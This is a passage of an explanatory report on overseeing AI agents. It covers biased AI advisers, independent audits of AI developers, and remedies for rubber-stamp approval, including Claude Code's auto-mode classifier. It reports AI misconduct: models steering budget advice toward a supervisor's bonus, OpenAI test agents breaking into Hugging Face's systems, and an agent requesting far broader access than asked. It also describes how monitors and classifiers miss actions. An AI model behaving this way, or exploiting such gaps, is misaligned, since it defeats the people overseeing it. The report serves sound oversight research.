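This experiment measured whether the chatbot steered people's choices, not whether those choices harmed them. The sponsored books were picked at random, not for being worse, and people in every group were about equally likely to keep their book when offered $1 instead. No group had a neutral adviser, and the researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had expressed more doubts about the others. A neutral adviser might therefore help most by making the case for the options the first adviser played down.

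Sometimes the user may not need a second adviser. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short prompt from the user defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. This takes little effort, but the user has to think to ask.

A neutral adviser may also receive information that the conflicted party has selected. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates a shopping assistant that asks mostly about the feature on which a sponsor's product does best. A mild commercial instruction had no effect, but an explicit instruction to ask slanted questions did. A second system could honestly follow the resulting answers and still recommend the wrong product.

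### Does an AI adviser change when it expects a review?

In the closest AI counterpart to the dot experiment, the stake belongs to a supervisor rather than the model. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight models how much of a company's research or marketing budget to fund. Cutting the budget would raise short-term income, and in half the trials the chief executive needed that extra income to earn a $250,000 bonus. Some models were told they reported to the chief executive, and others to the board or an external auditor.

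When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, and those that reported to the auditor recommended an extra 4.3%. This difference could be due to chance. A follow-up with four models gave stronger evidence of favouritism. The models cut an extra 12.2% when the bonus would go to their own supervisor and an extra 4.2% when it would go to another executive.

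So and Imas then told the models that an independent external auditor would review the recommendation before anyone acted on it. This made no detectable difference across the four models available for the comparison. The bonus effect went from 9.7 to about 11.1 percentage points, but the true change could be a modest fall or a larger rise. Telling the models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence them cut the effect to 1.9 points. The models were mostly older or smaller, so newer ones may respond differently, and the researchers collected some of the data months apart.

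Sharing responsibility may not make models less likely to report problems, as it does with people. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested chains of AI agents, each handling one step in a supply process. The results didn't support his prediction that agents told they shared responsibility would flag fewer faults as chains grew longer.

In his experiment, however, the agents' mistaken suspicions could mislead the reviewer, a separate model that had to work out from their reports where a fault had started. In one set of chains, when none of the agents had named the right step, the reviewer found it only 4% of the time. Deleting the line that gave each agent's own suspicion raised this to 45%, but also lowered accuracy from 71% to 56% when one of the agents had been right. Although these agents were mistaken rather than biased, a slanted report could mislead a neutral reviewer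 in the same way.

### From advisers to approvals

None of these experiments had people approve an AI agent's actions. The dot experiment applies most directly when an employee recommends the action, because the employee can rationalise and has a reputation to lose. An employee who expects a colleague to glance at the request might describe a risky command more favourably than one who is solely responsible. If the colleague can quickly list what the command would delete, they are likely to notice a misleading description.

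A company that sells an agent might also do less to make it safe because customers have their own reviewers, but the dot experiment provides little evidence about such business decisions. The agent itself can respond to a second reviewer only if its instructions mention one or its training has prepared it to expect one. An organisation can leave the reviewer out of the instructions more easily than it can hide a colleague from an employee.

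Sah and Loewenstein point out that keeping second opinions confidential could remove the first adviser's excuse for bias, but also the fear of exposure. Their results suggest telling the first adviser about the review when the reviewer can easily check the facts, and perhaps not mentioning it when the reviewer can't.

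## Do developers' incentives weaken review, and does outside appointment help?

The neutral advisers in the dot experiment had no stake in a wrong answer because the researchers paid them for accuracy. People who review AI systems rarely have incentives like these. A colleague who approves an agent's command usually has the same employer as the person who wants to run it, and outsiders who examine an AI company need the company to give them access. The strongest field evidence on changing reviewers' incentives comes from pollution audits at Indian factories, which involved no AI. Outside review of AI developers is too new for anyone to have measured whether it works.

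### How an incentive reaches a reviewer

A release deadline can cut a review short. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to find a *universal jailbreak*, a way round the safeguards that works for many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the version OpenAI launched. Lack of time before the launch would explain this, but that is an inference.

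Output targets can make reviewers lenient without anyone asking them to be, because they leave less attention for each review. This happened with the Robodebt staff and with the code reviewers whose company wanted twice as many pull requests.

False alarms can also push a company towards a weaker check. The company probably hears more complaints about false alarms than about misses, which users may never notice. For instance, the second stage of Anthropic's auto mode removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. This doesn't show that Anthropic put sales before safety, because a check can't stop dangerous actions if users get annoyed and switch it off.

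The company under review often controls what the reviewer sees. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from another nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators initially had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one investigator said the agents' results were often wrong or missing key details.

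Employees can tell a reviewer where to look, unless they fear the consequences. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is right, that fear could keep information from evaluators.

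A reviewer may also depend on the company for pay or future work. The clearest evidence comes from credit ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites Strobl and Xia's comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

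METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that developers have provided access and *tokens* (the units in which they meter use of their models). METR's *Updates* lists seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, reports and systems between October 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic could make that work much harder by withdrawing access, so METR has something to lose from a harsh report, although that isn't evidence that it has softened one. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the six months to August 2026.

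### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. Under the old system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. The low price suggests that auditors often reported measurements they had never taken.

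Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half the plants for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits.
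- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements best earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants still under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. At these plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. The reform made such false readings about 80% less likely.

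The next table shows catch rates calculated from the researchers' estimates, treating the repeat measurements as the truth. These are the highest rates consistent with the estimates, because they assume auditors never reported a violation where there was none.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| **Readings over the limit, by repeat measurement** | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| **Readings over the limit, by the auditor's report** | 15.5% | 33.1% |
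| **Highest possible catch rate** | 35% | 86% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the share of readings they reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at the reformed plants, so more honest auditors don't explain the difference. The same firms behaved differently when the terms changed, which is a concern for any organisation that relies on choosing trustworthy reviewers.

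Average pollution at the reformed plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the smaller fall in air pollution could be chance. Part of the estimated effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and those plants made most of the cuts. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that expected someone to act on them.

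### Four changes at once

The experiment does not isolate the effect of making auditors independent of the plants, because the reform also paid them more, checked their work and eventually rewarded accuracy. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. For example, an auditor on a flat fee could still take a bribe, and if plants chose their own auditors, one who faces repeat checks could still gain business by being lenient.

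Some less secure evidence suggests that checking auditors' work and paying them for accuracy had their own effects. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, but it rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants still under the old system. These findings fit Cymek's experiments on shared monitoring, in which people stopped loafing when they expected feedback on their own performance. Adopting only random assignment could therefore reduce false readings by much less than 80%.

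J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat has used software to assign auditors at random across the state since 2015, and that plants pay a fixed price for audits. J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, gives no estimate of how accurate the audits have been since then. In *The plumbing of third party audits*, the blogger gulzar05 (2017) argues that repeating audits is too much work for weak public agencies, and that the experiment depended on committed research staff to supervise the repeat visits.

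### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised that evaluators there would have "employee-like access".

Anthropic has come closer to that standard. In October, it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological and chemical risks for Anthropic, has less access and needs approval to publish.

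Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture also seems not to meet the independence requirement described in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, under which evaluators must not, for example, own Anthropic's shares or receive its funding.

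OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's safety tests. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

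Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can interview and can limit the supporting evidence Apollo publishes, but has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which lets readers know where the evidence is incomplete.

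In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded assessment yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

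### Audit laws and the White House accord

Illinois will be the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers' safety practices. Under SB 315, signed in July 2026, developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and make the largest models must hire independent auditors every year from 2028. The auditors will check whether each developer follows its published safety framework. State officials will receive the full reports and the public will get redacted summaries, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

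The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation of the Illinois law, which is 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company it covers. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, an industry group, objected that the law has private firms make subjective judgements without national standards. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, also objects that the profession the law relies on doesn't exist. The bill's House sponsor answered that small specialist firms and large accountancy firms could do the work.

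California regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. From 2029, its law AB 1405 will require auditors who check compliance with the state's AI laws to register. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, have interests likely to impair their objectivity, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months. A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary government credential. In September, the governor ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing credentialed auditors inside AI companies.

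Gujarat's old system also had such rules. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for false reports. They still falsely reported nearly three in ten readings as within the limit. Rules about who can audit may therefore achieve little if the client still chooses the auditor and nobody repeats the work.

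The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still because it is voluntary. In it, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

| | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer examines | What can follow from a bad finding |
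|---|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Anthropic | METR takes no payment | Risks, incidents and practices | Publication, with narrow redactions |
| **OpenAI's four assessors** | OpenAI | METR takes no payment; funding for the others is unclear | Agreed questions about models and safeguards | Publication, within agreed limits |
| **Illinois SB 315** | The developer | Presumably the developer | Compliance with the developer's safety framework | State penalties for violations |
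| **California AB 1405** | Whoever commissions the audit | Presumably the same party | Controls needed to comply with state law | No automatic consequence |
| **White House accord** | The developer | Not settled | Safety practices | No binding consequence |

None of these arrangements has a neutral party to assign the reviewer, a role the researchers filled in Gujarat. The reviewer also cannot halt a release, although bad publicity or a threatened penalty might persuade a company to delay one. The arrangements differ most in access and publication, where METR's terms at Anthropic are much stronger than Apollo's at OpenAI.

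### The case for insiders

Outside reviewers usually start with less context than the company's own staff. METR says that when it reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied partly on an unredacted copy, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and interviews with key employees. Without that help, METR would have had much less to examine.

Insiders can also be reasonably independent if the company separates them from sales. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of a credit rating agency where an internal surveillance team made more accurate judgements than the business-oriented team that produced the ratings. An AI company could similarly avoid tying its safety reviewers' pay and promotion to release dates, and these reviewers could start work immediately.

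Developers also have legitimate reasons to restrict outsiders, who might leak trade secrets or become a target for thieves. METR itself disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessors partly as extra capacity for a developer's own assessments, but acknowledges that they can also bring different methods and a fresh perspective.

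Outsiders find problems that insiders have left in place. AISI found its jailbreak in six hours. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, also found new vulnerabilities.

Embedded outsiders get more of an insider's context but may find it harder to stay detached. Duflo and colleagues cite an argument by Bazerman and others that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Gujarat's auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, so the experiment provides little evidence about evaluators who share an office with the people they assess.

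### From companies to single actions

Almost all of these outside bodies review models, safeguards or companies, but an overseer's second reviewer has to judge one proposed action, often within seconds. Even a very good METR report on a coding agent might not help a developer decide whether to approve a particular delete command a month later.

Outsiders can still test the reviewers who make those decisions. The closest examples are the attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems, which track agents' actions. Those attacks found vulnerabilities but did not measure a catch rate. An outside body could measure that rate by planting known cases, as Anthropic did when testing its own classifier.

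Repeating a random sample of reviews, as in Gujarat, would be harder for agents' commands. Under Gujarat's old system, nearly three in ten repeat measurements exposed a false reading. If one approved command in 1,000 is bad, even a perfect second reviewer would have to check 1,000 on average to find one. An organisation could limit the repeat checks to irreversible commands.

Random assignment of reviewers would be easier to copy. A developer who can choose which colleague approves a command may learn who asks the fewest questions, much as a factory could shop for a lenient auditor. If the approval system chose the colleague at random, lenient colleagues would no longer get more requests. The system would have to choose among people who know the project, because a colleague unfamiliar with its branches can't tell which ones are safe to delete.

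## Do other remedies work as well as a second reviewer?

A second reviewer spends time or computing power on every action they check. An organisation could instead get the first overseer to think harder, or send them fewer actions to judge. In one experiment, making people think before they followed an AI reduced over-reliance about as much as neutral second opinions did in another experiment. Letting an automated check handle routine actions seems to prevent many more bad approvals. But the evidence on making people think comes from studies of AI advice and older automation, and the main evidence on automated checks comes from a company that sells them.

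### Making the overseer think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick, habitual response at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them in AI-assisted decisions with 199 online workers. The workers saw pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrate, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it. It identified the right ingredient to remove in three-quarters of the meals.

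In one design, workers chose first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. The table gives average results for the three designs when workers chose which ingredient to remove.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Forced reflection | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | 64% | 48% | – |
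| **Chose correctly when the AI was wrong** | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| **Chose correctly overall** | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forced reflection raised the catch rate from 36% to 52%. But when the AI was wrong, people who had seen its suggestion still did much worse than people who had no AI. On the full task, which also counted the replacement ingredient, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

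Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have rejected more correct suggestions too. The averages imply they chose correctly about 72% of the time when a correct suggestion appeared at once, and 67% with forced reflection. That is about one extra false alarm for each extra catch, compared with 1.5 for the best peers in the film experiments. The tasks differed too much, and the five-point fall is too uncertain, to say which remedy is better.

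The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so judging first may work no better than a short delay. But a 30-second delay on each of 50 prompts adds 25 minutes to a session, and a developer who finds this annoying may switch the prompts off. Workers in the experiment rated the system as more complex when it made them reflect.

The experiment may also provide little evidence about the least careful overseers. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited for choosing, more than 55% of the time, to remove an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. That was a sensible way to clean the data, but a remedy for rubber-stamping most needs to work on people who answer without looking.

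An organisation could limit the delay to moments when people are likely to be careless. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) made people wait ten seconds before deciding, but only when their trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. This reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. Showing an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds when trust was low had neither effect. A coding tool could impose the delay on commands that nobody can undo, without measuring trust.

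Asking people to judge first is harder when they're reviewing an agent's commands than when they're assessing a meal. Developers often can't predict which command the agent will need next, and working it out would defeat the purpose of using an agent. But before an agent deletes branches, a developer could reasonably list the ones they expect it to delete.

### Holding the overseer to account

Telling people they will have to answer for their decisions takes little effort, but results are mixed. Skitka and colleagues tested this in a flight simulation published in 2000. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, report that automation bias fell when people were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, made pilots of highly automated aircraft accountable, it had no significant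 effect.

Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This finding came from an analysis after the experiment, and it doesn't show that feeling accountable made pilots careful. Careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots may also differ from people in a simulation because their job already makes them answerable for mistakes, so an experimenter's instruction may add little.

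The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An approval form that asks people what they checked could therefore collect sincere but false answers, so a log of the files they opened would be better evidence.

Kupfer and colleagues tested accountability with AI advice by having 93 people, mostly psychology students, use a dashboard to choose five of ten job applicants for each of two posts. For each post, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and people could discover this only by opening the applicants' details. Two groups read that they had to verify the dashboard's assessments. One of these groups also read that similar systems had made errors, while the other read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain it afterwards.

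The warning about errors made people check more than a control group did, but the message about responsibility didn't. Similarly, in Skitka's experiment with crews, learning about automation bias reduced one kind of error, but an instruction to verify did not. People may need a reason to expect errors more than a reminder of their duty. Those who checked more chose more suitable applicants, but they may also have been more capable to begin with.

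Rewards might work better than reminders. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that the usual way of giving people AI advice creates the wrong incentives. In an experiment with 180 people, new incentives significantly reduced over-reliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI. Small bonuses made no difference in Beck and colleagues' study, so the design of the reward probably matters.

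Rewarding or punishing overseers also requires knowing which of their decisions were wrong, and for most of an agent's commands nobody finds out.

### Planting known cases

Planted test cases solve that problem because the organisation already knows the right answer. In airport baggage screening, software sometimes adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it. An approval tool could occasionally show developers a harmful command that can't run, as Anthropic did in its tester experiment.

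Planted commands could also make people more alert by making bad commands less rare. Suppose one real command in 1,000 is bad, and the organisation plants a bad one in every 50 prompts. Bad commands then make up about 2.1% of what the overseer sees. If the overseer minds misses and false alarms equally, the earlier formula for when to reject an action gives a threshold of 999 without planted commands and about 47 with them. The overseer should therefore reject commands on much weaker evidence, which would catch more bad commands but also raise more false alarms. However, missing a planted command leads only to a bad score, so people may not treat it as seriously as a real one.

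The closest experimental evidence is about training. Kupfer and colleagues cite simulations of process control in which people who had experienced the system's errors during training later relied on it less. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether repeated tests would help someone approving an agent's commands.

A developer who approves 50 commands a day would see about 20 planted ones in a working month. Someone with a 14% catch rate would usually catch 0 to 6 of them, and someone with a 50% catch rate would usually catch 6 to 14. A month's results could therefore identify a very poor overseer but not detect a small improvement.

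The tests take little time, adding one prompt in 50, but designing them takes more work. If the planted commands look artificial, developers will learn to recognize tests rather than dangerous commands. The set also needs unusual but safe commands, to measure false alarms.

### Approving plans instead of commands

Developers could also approve an agent's plan once instead of approving each command. They reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which suggests that they read the plans. If a session contains 50 prompts that take 16 seconds each, a developer spends about 13 minutes on them, which is enough time to read one plan carefully.

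But the rejection rate doesn't show whether plan review stops dangerous actions. A plan can be sound when the commands that follow are not, so the commands still need to be checked. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. "Delete branches that we merged over a year ago" is a reasonable plan, but the agent might carry it out by matching names and delete a branch that someone is still using.

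### How auto mode handles routine actions

Anthropic's engineers describe three routes that an action can take in Claude Code's auto mode.

Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without a check, as do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode ignores rules so broad that they would allow almost any command. Edits to files inside the project also skip the check, because developers can review them later through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

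The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. It treats anything the user has not authorised as forbidden, so "clean up my branches" is not permission for a mass deletion. Without the earlier results, the classifier can't distinguish a job name the agent looked up from one it invented when the user says only "cancel my job". Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing facts, such as the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work.

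When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. The agent usually finds one or asks the user. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the assignment because the role went far beyond the request.

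Control returns to the person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running unattended, the process ends instead.

Only blocked actions trigger these limits, so they don't protect against actions that the classifier wrongly allows. At the reported false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach 20 false alarms after about 5,000 harmless actions. If false alarms were unrelated, three in a row would almost never happen, but an agent that keeps retrying the same harmless step could trigger them. So in most sessions, the person would take over only after something has repeatedly gone wrong.

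The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies her argument to AI agents. For example, a developer who has ignored a session for three hours may not know why the agent is trying to delete something.

### What the session data can and can't show

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from May and June 2026 and found that serious harm the user had not explicitly requested was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). The gap appeared at every severity level it tested.

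Anthropic did not randomly assign people to a mode, and developers have good reasons to choose manual approval for dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a promotional article by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when Claude Code reviews a colleague's code for him.

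An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, whichever mode the developer uses, a session on live systems has a 10% chance of serious harm and any other session has a 0.5% chance.

| | Sessions on live systems | Sessions with serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Manual approval** | 61% | 6.3% |
| **Auto mode** | 20% | 2.4% |

In this example, the choice of work explains the entire gap, and auto mode prevents nothing. The real difference in work may be much smaller, but Anthropic doesn't report adjusting for it.

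The rates among flagged sessions could also differ even if both modes were equally harmful overall. Suppose each mode had 20 seriously harmful sessions in 10,000, and the safety systems flagged all of them. If they flagged 317 sessions in total in manual mode and 833 in auto mode, the rates would again be 6.3% and 2.4%. This could happen if the systems flagged alarming actions even when the classifier had blocked them. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so outsiders can't rule this out or calculate a margin of error.

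Session length may have made auto mode look worse than it is. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, each session has more chances to go wrong, so a lower rate per session understates the improvement per action.

The model that graded the harm rated severity and how explicitly the user had asked for the action on separate scales. It had access only to the session record, so if an agent deleted a file that a colleague needed a week later, the deletion might look like harmless tidying.

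The second scale is a particular concern because the classifier makes mistakes on the same question. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A grading model could misread the same message as a request for the harmful action, which would then be left out of the count. This could happen in either mode, but in auto mode it would hide the harms that the classifier is most likely to let through.

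Anthropic could test auto mode more convincingly by randomly choosing which users get it as their default. Graders who don't know which mode each session used could then review a sample of all sessions, flagged or not. Until then, the tester experiment is better evidence that the classifier stops dangerous commands more often than a typical overseer does, because the classifier and the testers judged the same commands.

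### Where a second reviewer still fits

Auto mode replaces the first reviewer more than it adds a second. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But Anthropic's testers caught so few dangerous commands that a developer reviewing these changes alone may give little protection, so a second human approver seems most useful here.

Before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer built a similar prototype, in which a small model approved about 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person over Slack. At that rate, a session with 50 commands would need five human decisions. Vorwerck gives no catch rate for the prototype, but a reviewer can spend far more time on each command when there are five than when there are 50. The same reviewer could take over after three blocks in a row, when a bad action is more likely than usual.

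Forced reflection would also be easier to ask of this second approver than of the developer. The second approver could write down what each command should affect before seeing it, about five times a day. Planted cases could give each approver an individual score, which prevented loafing in Cymek's pairs. For longer tasks, a colleague could review the plan and leave the commands to the automated check.

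The table compares these remedies with two kinds of second reviewer. The results come from different tasks, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

| Remedy | Effect on bad approvals | Effect on false alarms | Time | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral adviser** | Over-reliance fell by 12 points with the best peers | Rose by 6 points | The adviser's time, plus reading the opinion | Randomised, with AI advice on film reviews |
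| **Second human approver** | Second readers found 13% more cancers | 6.5 for each extra cancer found | A second full review | Large screening record without AI; laboratory pairs often did no better than one person |
| **Forced reflection** | Over-reliance fell by 16 points on the easier measure | Rose by about 5 points, by calculation | Up to 30 seconds per decision | Randomised, with AI advice on meals |
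| **Individual accountability** | Fewer errors in one flight simulation, no clear effect on pilots | Unclear | Almost none | Mixed, mostly from older automation |
| **Planted cases with feedback** | Probably fewer | Could rise | One extra prompt in 50, plus designing the tests | Indirect, from training with older automation |
| **Approving whole plans** | Unknown | Unknown | One longer decision instead of many short ones | Usage figures only |
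| **Automated check (auto mode)** | Missed 11% of dangerous commands, against 86% for testers | 0.4% of actions | Far fewer interruptions | Direct tests on an agent's commands, but run by its developer |
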